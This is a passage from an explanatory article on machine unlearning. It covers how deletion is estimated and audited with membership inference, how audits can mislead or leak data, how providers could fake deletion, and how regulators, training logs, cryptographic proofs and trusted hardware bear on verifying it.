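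Gunn's scheme, designed with language models in mind, only predicts how the retrained reference would behave, such as how likely it would be to produce a given sentence, without building that model. During training, the developer computes how the result would respond to small random changes in the weight given to each example. The developer can later combine many of these responses to estimate the retrained model's behaviour for any small forget set. If training is stable, meaning that small changes in the data have a limited effect on the measured behaviour, the developer can make the error as small as they like, but the resources needed grow roughly with the inverse square of the error.

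Gunn tested the scheme on microgpt, a miniature language model trained on a list of names. The forget set was the 18 names containing the letter x, and the task was to predict how well a model trained without them would handle the name "max". With 500 random changes, the predictions came close to the true result. Gunn did not measure how stability changes with the number of weights or training examples, which could determine how many deletions the method supports in a larger model.

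## Membership inference audits and how they can mislead

Most unlearning methods that developers use on language models, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, come with no certificate of deletion. An auditor has to test the finished model to check whether the method deleted the forget set, usually by membership inference. If the auditor can reliably tell from the model's behaviour that it trained on an example in the forget set, some of that example's influence remains.

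### Scoring one example

A model's confidence about one example reveals little by itself, because a model that never trained on an easy example will be confident about it too. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues dealt with this in the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which compares the model with others whose history the auditor knows:

1. Train a set of comparison models, half of them with the example in the data and half without it.
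2. Record the probability p that each model gives to the correct answer, and convert it to a score, log(p/(1 − p)). This spreads out probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the scores then roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores of the models that trained on the example, and another to the scores of the models that did not.
4. Find the released model's score, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

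Jamie Hayes and colleagues adapted the attack to unlearning and called it U-LiRA. In their version, the first group of comparison models trains on the example and then unlearns it with the method being audited.

Suppose an auditor is testing for a patient's record, and the comparison models give the correct diagnosis these scores, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group:

| Comparison models | Average score | Probability at that score |
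|---|---|---|
| Trained on the record | 4 | 98% |
| Trained on the record, then unlearned it | 2 | 88% |
| Never trained on the record | 0 | 50% |

The released model scores 2. Ordinary LiRA compares models that trained on the record with models that never did, and 2 is halfway between their averages, so the ratio is 1 and the auditor learns nothing. U-LiRA compares models that unlearned the record with models that never trained on it:

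ratio = exp(−(2 − 2)²/2) / exp(−(2 − 0)²/2) = e² ≈ 7.4

An auditor who started at even odds would now put the odds at about 7 to 1 that the model had been trained on the record and then unlearned it. But about one in 44 models that were never trained on the record would also score 2 or more, so a serious audit combines evidence from many examples.

### From correct guesses to a bound on epsilon

With many examples, an auditor can also measure how badly a method fails. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sahasrajit Sarmasarkar, Anastasia Koloskova and Sanmi Koyejo set up a guessing game whose results give a lower bound on epsilon:

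1. Divide a pool of candidate examples into batches, and draw a hidden sign for each batch, with half of them plus and half minus.
2. Train a model on the retain set and the plus batches, then use the method under audit to unlearn the plus batches. The minus batches never enter training.
3. Give the unlearned model to the auditor, who guesses the signs and may abstain on the harder batches.
4. Count the correct guesses, then repeat with new signs.

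The auditor makes these guesses with a form of LiRA and also knows the starting weights and the order of the training data. That makes the game a stricter test than an attack by an outsider.

If deletion is exact, every list of signs leads to the same distribution of models, and the auditor can do no better than chance. Now suppose the method satisfies a certificate with some ε and with δ = 0. Each list then produces models within a factor e^ε of the retrained reference, so any two lists produce models within e^(2ε) of each other. With two batches there are only two possible lists, and the auditor picks the right one with probability at most

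e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 1)

If the auditor is right 90 per cent of the time over a very long series of runs, e^(2ε) must be at least 9, so ε is at least 1.1. With more batches, the formula counts how many lists would give each number of correct guesses. To allow for luck, the auditor rejects a value of ε only if that value would produce a score as high as the observed average less than 5 per cent of the time.

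The main tests used a small network trained on CIFAR-100. For methods without a valid certificate, the pool held 4,500 images, each image was its own batch, and the auditor guessed 3,000 signs in each run. The pool was either a random sample or came from largely different categories than the retain set. The lower bounds on ε were:

| Method | Random pool | Pool from largely different categories |
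|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 |
| Hessian-based step | 142.5 | 10 |

An ε of 80 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of e^80, which is no guarantee. The Hessian-based method is related to the Newton step, and its certificate didn't apply here because the network's loss isn't convex. Heuristics don't always fail this audit, however. Another heuristic, which alternates training on the retain set with gradient ascent on the forget set, had bounds of 0, 18 and 66 on the separate categories as the ascent steps became less frequent.

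These figures are for deleting about 2,250 images at once, and small leaks add up over that many images. By the paper's formula, an auditor needs to be right only about two times in three to get a bound of 80.

For the certified methods, noisy fine-tuning and rewind-to-delete, the bounds were close to 0. These methods reveal so little about any one image that the auditor had to use six batches of 750 images instead. Using batches also lowers the highest bound the audit can give. With six batches and 100 runs, the maximum is about 3.2 even if every guess is right, while the limit for the audit of single images is above 1,000. The bounds of 0 and 142.5 are therefore not directly comparable. The result for noisy fine-tuning does show that the auditor did no better than chance.

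The auditor also did no better than chance when noisy fine-tuning had a target ε of 100,000, which is too large for the certificate to give a meaningful guarantee. Either the method deletes much more than its proof guarantees or the attack was too weak to find what remained. A high bound is evidence against deletion, but a bound of 0 doesn't prove deletion, because a better attack might still succeed. On simple convex problems, the measured bounds came much closer to the certified values, which suggests that weak attacks explain part of the gap for neural networks.

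The conversion assumes δ = 0, but certificates for methods that add Gaussian noise need a δ above 0, so even a high bound doesn't strictly contradict them.

Results can also change with the data. On a small language model trained on Shakespeare's plays, gradient ascent had a bound of only 0.17, compared with 16.06 for fine-tuning on the retain set. A developer who tested gradient ascent only on Shakespeare might conclude that it deletes data.

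### Choosing what to compare the model with

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, propose an audit that needs neither a retrained reference nor many comparison models. They tested ten unlearning methods on six datasets. Hessian-based methods failed even with a formal certificate, which agrees with the result above. Fine-tuning methods passed, although fine-tuning on the retain set had bounds above 80 on CIFAR-100. Ye and colleagues add that such methods can succeed even when the target data remain in the original dataset. If so, their audit may be measuring whether a model lacks information about the data, regardless of whether it was trained on them.

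An audit can also wrongly reject a model that never saw the data. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, gives the example of two models trained from scratch on the same retain set with different batch sizes. Their output distributions differ slightly, so a test that flags any difference from the reference will reject a safe model. Ribero and two collaborators instead test whether a model's outputs are closer to a retrained model's or to the original model's.

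Retrained models passed this relative test. Among simplified versions of several approximate methods, only one that uses random labels passed, while fine-tuning, pruning and selective synaptic dampening failed. The test is lenient, since a model that has moved just over halfway from the original to the retrained reference would pass, and this makes fine-tuning's failure more telling.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, found that a common membership test can reject exact retraining too. They fine-tuned two language models, with about 1 and 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 documents. They then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point without 200 of those documents. An attack that tries to separate the 200 from other unseen documents should have an AUC of about 0.5 on the retrained model. They took their documents from two standard benchmarks:

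| Benchmark | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA | 0.122 | 0.257 |

An AUC far below 0.5 is as bad as one far above, because in both cases the attack can separate the two groups. An auditor who relied on BookMIA would have concluded that exact retraining had failed to delete the books.

BookMIA labels books by whether they were probably in a base model's pretraining data. The 200 deleted books had one label and the comparison books had the other, so the two sets came from different populations. Fine-tuning on 800 more books like the deleted ones probably made the model better at predicting all books from that population, including those it had not been trained on. When Gulati and Wunder compared the deleted books with unused books from the same population, the AUC for Qwen rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this comparison only after seeing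 the problem, and only for Qwen. A check before fine-tuning would not have revealed the problem, because the AUC was then about 0.46.

A score near 0.5 can be equally misleading, because a model that predicts everything badly gives an attacker little evidence of which documents it was trained on. Gulati and Wunder tried seven strengths of a method that alternates gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Four of them had an average AUC between 0.45 and 0.55, the range that counts as passing, but all four badly damaged the model. Its perplexity on retained documents, which measures how poorly it predicts them, rose to between 12.7 and 49 million times its previous value.

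Gulati and Wunder therefore add two conditions. The model's loss on the forget set must move at least half as far as retraining moves it, with little movement on the retain set, and perplexity may rise by no more than 10 per cent. On ArxivMIA with Llama, exact retraining met all the conditions in each of three runs. They also tested gradient ascent with retain training, NPO with retain training, and a teacher-student method called SCRUB, but none of these did the same at any setting they tried. The result covers only small models and one fine-tuning technique, so it doesn't rule out success in other settings.

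### Language models trained once on a vast corpus

These experiments were possible because Gulati and Wunder controlled the fine-tuning and could repeat it. A language model's pretraining data are much harder to audit. In the test of noisy fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the auditor ran training and unlearning a thousand times for calibration before the audit began, 50 times for each of 20 possible lists of signs. For a large language model, even one retraining usually costs too much. Without comparison models, an auditor has to use cruder measures, such as how well the model predicts a text, which partly reflect how predictable the text is for any model.

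Pretraining also typically uses most documents only once, so each leaves a weaker trace than an image used in dozens of training passes. If the average scores for models trained with and without a document differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, the best possible guess from one score about whether the document was used is right 52 per cent of the time. Gulati and Wunder's models, by contrast, were trained on their documents six times.

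Near-duplicates also complicate these audits. If a novel is in the forget set but long quotations from it remain in the retain set, a model that never trained on the novel's file will still predict many of its sentences well, so its scores will overlap with those of a model that did. An AUC near 0.5 would be the right result for deletion of the file, but it would not show whether the model can recite the novel.

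Stronger attacks detect much that weaker ones miss. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* introduces a stricter version of U-LiRA for text and reports that it detects supposedly unlearned texts with very high confidence. A low score from a weak attack on a language model is therefore poor evidence that the model no longer retains the text.

Even a strong membership attack can miss a secret that a model reveals only in response to a particular prompt. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) planted secrets in training data in several ways and compared the standard audits. LiRA missed one kind of hidden secret, and a verifier built for unlearning missed nearly all of them. In one case, the right prompt still recovered the secret every time after unlearning. The model had learned to respond to that prompt from other documents in the retain set, and a correct deletion procedure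 preserves what the model learned from that set. In the reverse case, every membership audit flagged a text that the paper's extraction attacks couldn't recover.

### When unlearning exposes more than it hides

Unlearning can make an example easier to detect. In the earlier example, models trained on the patient's record had an average score of 4, and models never trained on it had an average of 0. A score of 4 from the original model therefore gives a likelihood ratio of e^8, or about 3,000. Suppose gradient ascent then pushes the score down to −5, so that the model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.7 per cent. If −5 is typical of models that unlearned the record this way, and the standard deviation is still 1, the ratio is e^12.5, or about 270,000. The model no longer states the diagnosis, but the unusually low probability it gives the diagnosis is strong evidence that the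 patient's record was in the original training data.

Attackers can exploit unlearning that forgets too much. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, describe an earlier attack based on signs that a model has forgotten too much or too little. The attack needs only the labels the unlearned model returns, not its probabilities or access to the original model.

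Someone with both the original and unlearned models can infer more about the deleted data than someone with only one, as Min Chen and colleagues warned in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020). *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) also reports that unlearning increases exposure when an attacker can use both models. Gulati and Wunder measured how well the change in a model's loss identifies deleted documents after exact retraining. Their two best detectors distinguished deleted documents from retained ones with AUCs between 0.9936 and 0.9999.

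Even with an AUC that high, many of a detector's flags can be wrong when deletions are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of deleted documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of retained ones. If there are 100 retained documents for every deleted one, it flags on average one retained document for every 0.95 deleted ones, so slightly more than half its flags are wrong. At that ratio, Gulati and Wunder project that between 37 and 79 per cent of their best detectors' flags would be correct. That is too unreliable to identify one person for certain, but far better than picking a document at random.

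Unlearning can also expose people who never asked for deletion. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, study membership inference on data outside the forget set. According to *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025), approximate unlearning can weaken the privacy of retained records even when the original model had a differential privacy guarantee.

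### What an auditor learns about other people

Audits themselves can leak information about retained records. Tang and colleagues consider a model owner who may carry out only part of the unlearning update, and an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about the rest of the data. The auditor can only send the model queries and read the answers. Let α be the chance of approving an owner who cheated and α′ the chance of rejecting an honest one. Let β be the advantage the auditor gains in guessing whether a particular record is in the retain set. For convex models, they prove that

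β ≥ min(κ, 1) × (1 − α − α′) − a term that shrinks as the training set grows

The constant κ measures how closely the trace of that record resembles that of the forget set. Removing the forget set shifts the model's weights slightly, and so does leaving out one retained record. If the two shifts point in similar directions, a query that reveals one also reveals the other. To avoid such queries, the auditor would need to know what is in the retain set, which is what the owner wants to protect.

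Suppose the audit makes each kind of error 5 per cent of the time, and κ is 0.2. Ignoring the shrinking term, β is then at least 0.18, so the auditor can guess whether the record is present with 59 per cent accuracy instead of 50. Tang and colleagues give 0.2 for the most exposed record when the forget set is no more than a tenth of the data. For most records κ is close to 0. It also falls as the forget set grows, roughly with the square root of its size, so small requests, which are the kind individuals make under privacy law, carry the greatest risk for others.

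Tests on logistic regression agreed with the proof. Tang and colleagues saw the same tension in networks trained on shopping records and on CIFAR-10, but they have no proof for such models.

A regulator might accept a leak of this size, since it goes to an auditor and not to the public. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) compares eleven existing methods and finds that none combines a clear audit signal with low leakage and good performance. It proposes a scheme that strengthens the signal unlearning leaves and hides it from ordinary users, so only an auditor with internal access can see it. This reduces the leak to outsiders, but the auditor still has to trust that the provider has supplied the right model and hasn't tampered with the answers.

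### Providers who fake deletion

A provider may have reason to cheat, since retraining is expensive and the data may be valuable. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out that training on different datasets can produce the same model, so a provider could leave its model untouched and claim that training without the forget set would have produced it.

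Users can respond by planting marked examples in their own data, asking for deletion, and checking that the marks no longer affect the model. They can also demand a record of the unlearning run. In 2024 Binchi Zhang and colleagues showed in *Verification of Machine Unlearning Is Fragile* that a dishonest provider could defeat both checks. The provider can forge a plausible record by using retained data to imitate the effect of the deleted data. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, their survey of verification methods, that a provider can also choose which tests to publish, since the same model can pass one test and fail another.

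Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, measured how easily a provider can fool checks that use only a model's answers. Their simulated provider made the answers about the forget set resemble those of an unlearned model, without changing the layers that hold what the network learned. They tested this on three image datasets against checks based on accuracy, on LiRA, and on the change in outputs between the two models. The fakes passed 97.0 per cent of the time when the deletion request covered a whole category of images, and 97.7 per cent when it covered individual images. LiRA was the hardest check to fool, but at least 94 per cent of the fakes passed it on every dataset.

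Zhou and colleagues' own check examines the network's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. For each image in the forget set, it compares the original model with the submitted one in four ways:

- whether different units in the network respond to the image;
- how far the image's representation has moved;
- whether its nearest neighbours among other images have changed;
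- how strongly other images of the same category still cluster around it.

The check makes the same measurements on similar retained images, to discount changes that affect the whole model. It accepts a submission only if at least two of the four measures show a larger effect on the forget set than chance would explain. For whole categories, it rejected 99.5 per cent of the fakes and accepted 98.9 per cent of genuine unlearning runs. For individual images, it rejected 99.8 per cent of the fakes and accepted 94.9 per cent of genuine runs.

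The high rejection rates are less surprising given that the fakes were not designed to alter the representations. Zhou and colleagues argue that altering them would be harder and take more resources, since the changes would have to affect the forget set in several ways without harming the rest of the model. A provider could cheat more simply by deleting only part of the data. When the provider carried out three quarters of a request on CIFAR-10, the check still accepted the result 84 per cent of the time if the request covered a whole category and 65 per cent if it covered individual images.

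A representation check can also accept a model that doesn't match the retrained reference. Zhou and colleagues count SCRUB and other approximate methods as genuine unlearning, so by their measure the check is correct when it accepts them. But SCRUB failed Gulati and Wunder's audit on language models in every setting they tried. The check can catch a provider who did nothing and still approve one who honestly ran a method that leaves the data's influence behind.

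The experiments covered only image classifiers, and the auditor needs both the original model and the new one. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the audit software reports representations from the model the provider submitted. If the provider controls that software, it could falsify these representations just as it could falsify answers, unless something outside the model, such as a cryptographic proof, ties them to a particular computation. Thudi and colleagues had similarly argued in 2021 that the only auditable claim a provider can make is that it ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny.

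## Records, cryptographic proofs and what regulators accept

Someone who asks a company to delete their data can rarely inspect the company's model, so European law makes the company responsible for the evidence. Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can have personal data erased "without undue delay" if, for example, the company no longer needs the data, the person withdraws consent, or the company had no lawful reason to use it. This right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims. The company normally has a month to respond. Articles 5 and 24 add a duty of accountability, under which the company must comply with the law and be able to demonstrate that it does.

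None of these articles mentions a retrained reference, an epsilon or any other measure of deletion. A company can easily document that it removed a record from a training database. Whether it must also deal with a model trained on that record depends on whether the model contains personal data, which regulators have disagreed about.

### When a model contains personal data

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models don't store personal data, because they hold fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them. On this view, people have rights over the training data and a model's answers, but not over its weights.

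The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a more cautious position in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. A model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. To treat it as anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, a regulator has to be satisfied that two things are very unlikely:

- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model;
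- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

The regulator must consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain personal data from the model, including people who were never meant to have access to it. The developer can support its case with records of how it chose and cleaned the data, how it limited memorisation during training, and who tested the model and how. The EDPB expects those tests to cover membership inference, attribute inference (guessing a missing detail about a person), theft of data from the model, regurgitation of training text, and reconstruction of the training data.

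The EDPB's privacy standard already includes adversarial testing. This resembles a recovery test, except that the attacker is after personal data rather than hazardous knowledge. It does not check whether the model matches one retrained without the deleted data, so it can give a different result from a standard that does. If a hospital retrains its model without one patient's record, deletion of that record is exact, but the new model may still reproduce other patients' records and so fail the EDPB's test.

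The opinion sets no numerical threshold, and a small probability can still mean many disclosures. If one answer in a million contained someone's personal data, a service that answers a billion questions a day would disclose such data a thousand times daily. A developer and a regulator could agree on the measured probability but disagree about whether it is insignificant.

If a developer used personal data unlawfully, the opinion allows a regulator to order the developer to erase part of the training data or, where that isn't possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. The opinion also mentions unlearning as a possible response when someone shows that a model has memorised their data, but it doesn't specify how well the unlearning has to work.

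### What the British and Irish regulators have asked for

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), consulted developers and others on how to apply people's data rights to generative AI. According to the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, published in December 2024, developers mainly said that retraining a model to remove the influence of one person's data was impractical, and proposed output filters instead. Civil society groups argued that a model that cannot respect people's rights is unlawful, so its developer must retrain it. Most comments on machine unlearning discussed theory and offered little evidence of practical use.

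The ICO concluded that filters may not be enough because they suppress the data without removing it from the model. It said companies need a way to carry out requests on the training data, and on the trained model too if it contains personal data. But it noted that the right to erasure isn't absolute. A company that relies on its legitimate interests can refuse a request if those interests override the person's.

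In October 2026 the ICO announced the results of its work with the largest developers. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO chose 11 companies based on risk, market share and the kind of data they trained on. It paused its work with one of them, xAI, because of a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok. The other ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

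DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) lists three kinds of commitment: clearer information for the public, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples, both changes to privacy documents. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it processes personal data at each stage of model development. Apple promised to add its purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its privacy documents.

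None of the reported commitments includes removing a person's data from trained weights. Better ways to exercise rights might one day include such removal, but the ICO acknowledged that current training practices make it technically hard to comply with the law, and it has raised the problem with the government. According to *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026), the regulator regards removal from an already trained model as an open problem. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) describes the regulator's concern that attackers can increasingly extract training data, including passwords and the keys that give software access to online services.

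Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies on behalf of the EU because their European headquarters are in Dublin. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. Companies take part in this kind of supervision voluntarily, usually before launching a product, and it is separate from formal inquiries.

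The Irish report has a chapter on good documentation and common pitfalls, and defines two main documents. A data protection impact assessment sets out a project's likely effects on people, and a legitimate interests assessment weighs the company's reasons for using data against people's rights. Both can show that a company thought about the risks before training, but neither measures how much a record still influences the model's weights. The chapters on particular legal issues cover the right to object but not the right to erasure.

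Most of these engagements ended in recommendations, according to the Data Protection Commission's summary page for its *DPC AI Insights Report*. The improvements it lists concern companies' legal basis for using data, transparency, collecting less data, and protecting children. Neither the Irish report nor the British commitments, then, make removing data from model weights a general requirement. In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), dated 4 December, the Irish regulator says it has been in contact with several global technology companies about agents and the training of related models.

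### Orders to destroy models and files

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete whole models. It alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The FTC's 2021 order required Everalbum to delete those photos, any face data collected without proper consent, and every model or algorithm developed even partly from this data. The company also had to confirm the deletion to the FTC in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

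The sworn statement was the evidence. The company had to delete the whole model, so nobody had to separate the influence of some photos from the influence of others. That was manageable for a photo app, but the developer of a large language model could lose its main product. The order also depended on the company knowing which models it had trained on the photos.

Copyright cases have raised the more basic question of whether the weights contain a copy of the work. Two courts gave different answers within a week of each other in November 2025.

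GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts, only what they have learned from the training data as a whole. The court found that simple prompts produced the lyrics largely word for word, and that the lyrics were too long and complex for this to be chance. It concluded that the weights contained copies, even though the lyrics existed there only as probabilities, because a user could make them readable again. The court also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining didn't apply, because it covers copying for analysis but not keeping whole lyrics in a model. The judgment was open to appeal.

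Getty Images argued in the High Court in London that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was itself an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The court accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could in principle be an infringing copy. But it held that Stable Diffusion was not one, because its weights did not store or reproduce the photographs, even though training on them had changed the weights. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

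The rulings conflict less than they first appear to. They apply different laws, and the Munich court had outputs that reproduced the songs, while Getty had dropped its claim about the images that Stable Diffusion produced. Still, extraction can be evidence of infringement without showing that a deletion failed. Under the Munich reasoning, a model that recites a song contains a copy of it. But lyrics appear on many websites, so a model retrained without one copy might still recite the song from the others. That model would match the retrained reference for the deleted copy and still infringe the songwriter's rights.

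In the US case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over roughly 480,000 books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. Under the $1.5 billion settlement in 2025, Anthropic agreed to destroy the downloaded files and the copies made from them, and to certify that it had done so. The agreement didn't require it to delete or alter any model. Certified destruction of a dataset is useful evidence about future training, but it doesn't change the data's influence on existing weights.

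### Data lineage, logs and checkpoints

Developers can delete a document's influence only if they know where the document went. Data lineage is the record of where each item came from, when developers collected it, how they changed it, and which models they trained on it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, suggest that companies map and inventory what they scrape and attach timestamps to it. The aim is to collect less data and keep it accurate, but the same records would help developers find a document after a deletion request.

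Thudi and colleagues describe a training log format called proof of learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues designed to show that a developer had trained a model. The log contains a series of checkpoints, the batch of examples used at each step, and the update settings, such as the learning rate. To check a step, an auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the update on the recorded batch, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The auditor has to allow small differences because chips vary in how they round numbers.

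A good log also makes exact deletion possible. The procedure in *Unlearning at Scale* records the order of the examples, the random seed and the learning rate for every small batch. To delete a document, the developer returns to a checkpoint from before the document was first used and replays the rest of the run without it. If the software and hardware behave identically, the resulting model is bit-for-bit the same as one trained without the document.

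How much computation this saves depends on where the documents fall in the run. Suppose that training uses each document once, in random order. The developer has to return to the first of the documents in the request, so for k documents

expected share of training to replay = k / (k + 1)

Removing a single document requires replaying half the training run on average, and removing nine requires replaying 90 per cent. A hazardous subject would involve thousands of documents, so replaying would be nearly the same as retraining.

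Amnesiac unlearning is another way to use the log, and it takes less computation. The developer stores the change that each batch made to the weights and later subtracts the changes that came from the deleted data. This isn't exact, because the deleted data also affected every later step. For instance, a model might have one weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training example. An example of 10 moves it to 5, and an example of 20 then moves it to 12.5. Subtracting the first change of 5 leaves 7.5, but a model trained only on the second example would have a weight of 10.

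### Two datasets and the same weights

Thudi and colleagues argue that an auditor can't, in general, confirm deletion by comparing the weights with the training log, because a training step uses only the average update over a batch, and two different batches can have the same average.

In the one-weight model, for example, suppose a batch contains the values 149 and 51, which average 100, and the person whose value is 149 asks for deletion. The developer leaves the model unchanged but edits the log, replacing the batch with 98 and 102. Their average is also 100, so the update is the same. An auditor who repeats the step will get exactly the next checkpoint, and the log no longer contains 149.

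Thudi and colleagues call this forging. To forge a step in a real network, they sample many candidate batches from the remaining data and choose the one whose update is closest to the original. The match doesn't have to be perfect, since auditors tolerate small errors. If a developer can forge every step that used the deleted data, the same weights could have come from training with or without that data. An auditor can't tell which by inspecting the weights, so the audit has to cover the procedure instead.

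The argument concerns what is possible, and later work suggests that forging a real network is much harder than forging the example, where a forger has to match only a single number. In a network, the forger has to match the updates to all the weights at once.

In 2023 Teodora Baluta and colleagues gave conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the same checkpoint. Every checkpoint they sampled met the conditions, including in set-ups where earlier work had reported successful forging. The results differed because Baluta's team and the earlier work allowed different amounts of error, and the team found that small errors grow into visible differences as training continues. Mohamed Suliman and colleagues later found that the errors in existing forgeries are large enough for an auditor to tell them apart from ordinary rounding. They also found that many different batches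 may give the same update in theory, but that one made of valid data, such as images whose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, is hard to find.

A strict auditor who can repeat the steps precisely would therefore catch the known forgeries. Inspecting the weights alone is still not enough, because the auditor needs the log, the checkpoints and matching hardware. A developer could also cheat more simply, by keeping two sets of data from the beginning or restoring a deleted record in the next training run. Dealing with this requires the developer to commit to its data before anyone asks for a deletion.

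### A proof protocol, step by step

Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, designed a protocol to work even if the developer is dishonest at any stage. They reached it by ruling out simpler ones. Handing over the weights and the dataset fails because of forging. Proving only that the unlearning procedure ran is not enough, since the developer may have lied about how it trained the original model. Even if the developer proves both the training and the unlearning, it could put the record back later.

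The protocol uses two standard cryptographic tools, a hash function and a SNARK. A hash function turns any data into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find different data that produces the same string. A developer commits to the data by publishing the string. A SNARK is a short proof that a computation was done correctly, and anyone can check it much faster than they could repeat the computation.

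1. **Agree on the procedure.** The developer specifies how it will initialise, train and unlearn. Any random choices come from a recorded seed, so each function always gives the same result from the same inputs.
2. **Commit to an empty start.** The developer publishes a commitment to the initial model and to a dataset with nothing in it.
3. **Prove the training.** Users submit records, and the developer labels each with its owner's identifier. After training on them, it publishes a commitment to the new model and dataset, with a proof that the agreed training function led from the previous commitment to this one.
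4. **Prove the update.** The developer collects deletion requests, runs the agreed unlearning function, and publishes another commitment and proof.
5. **Prove non-membership.** Each person who asked for deletion receives a proof that their record isn't in the dataset behind the new commitment.
6. **Keep the chain going.** Every later round of training or unlearning has to start from the last commitment, so the developer can't quietly add the record again.

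The non-membership proofs rely on a hash chain. Each entry's hash includes the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry would change every later hash. A patient who keeps the commitments can therefore check each new version of the model without seeing other patients' records or repeating the training.

Eisenhofer and colleagues implemented the protocol for linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks that sort examples into two classes. These models are tiny compared with language models because the proofs take so much computation to produce. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported one of the faster systems for proving neural network training. For an image network with 10 million weights, the proof took about 15 minutes for each training step on 16 images, although checking it took only 0.13 seconds. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost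 three years. A language model with a billion weights is a hundred times larger.

The value of such a proof also depends on the unlearning function. Eisenhofer and colleagues tried retraining, amnesiac unlearning and gradient ascent. For all three, the protocol proves that the developer ran the function correctly and that the record is no longer on the list of training data. With retraining, this amounts to a proof of exact deletion. But gradient ascent may leave the record's influence in the weights, as it did in the CIFAR-100 audit, even though the proof is just as valid.

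### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware gives similar evidence with far less computation. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to read or change. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it ran. A developer could train a model or make it unlearn data this way, and give the auditor a signed record linking the code, a hash of the data and the resulting weights. In 2022 Jiasi Weng and colleagues proposed such a system for unlearning, based on Intel's SGX, in response to Thudi and colleagues' call for checks on the procedure. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips have a comparable mode, which makes the approach more plausible for large models.

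The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between the processor and its memory, to extract the secret keys that Intel and AMD chips use to sign these statements. With a stolen key, an attacker can sign a false statement. The developer may own the machines, so the party with the strongest reason to cheat could also have the easiest access. Running the job in a data centre that someone else controls would reduce the risk.

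| Evidence | Whom the auditor has to trust | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement | The developer | Whatever the developer swears to, with legal penalties for lying |
| Training log | The developer, unless it committed to the log in advance | That each recorded batch leads to the next checkpoint |
| Cryptographic proof | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound | That the agreed procedure led from the committed data to the committed model |
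| Trusted hardware | The chip maker and whoever can reach the machine | The same, with much less computation |

### What a valid proof leaves open

The protocol identifies a record by its exact contents and its owner. A second copy of a patient's record that differs by one comma has a different hash, so the proof that the first copy was deleted remains valid even if the second is still there. The same is true of a paraphrase, a translation or an identical copy that someone else submitted. Thudi and colleagues use Lego to ask whether, if two friends lend you identical bricks and one wants theirs back, you have to take your castle apart or can hand over the other friend's spare brick. For data, the answer depends on whether the person wants a particular file removed or wants the model not to know what was in it.

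Deletion is harder to prove for text scraped from the web, because no user submitted it and perhaps nobody knows who it concerns. The developer must first decide which documents belong in the forget set. It can search for near-duplicates, but someone must choose how similar two texts have to be to count as copies. A regulator could confirm that the developer followed its own rule and still think the rule was too narrow.

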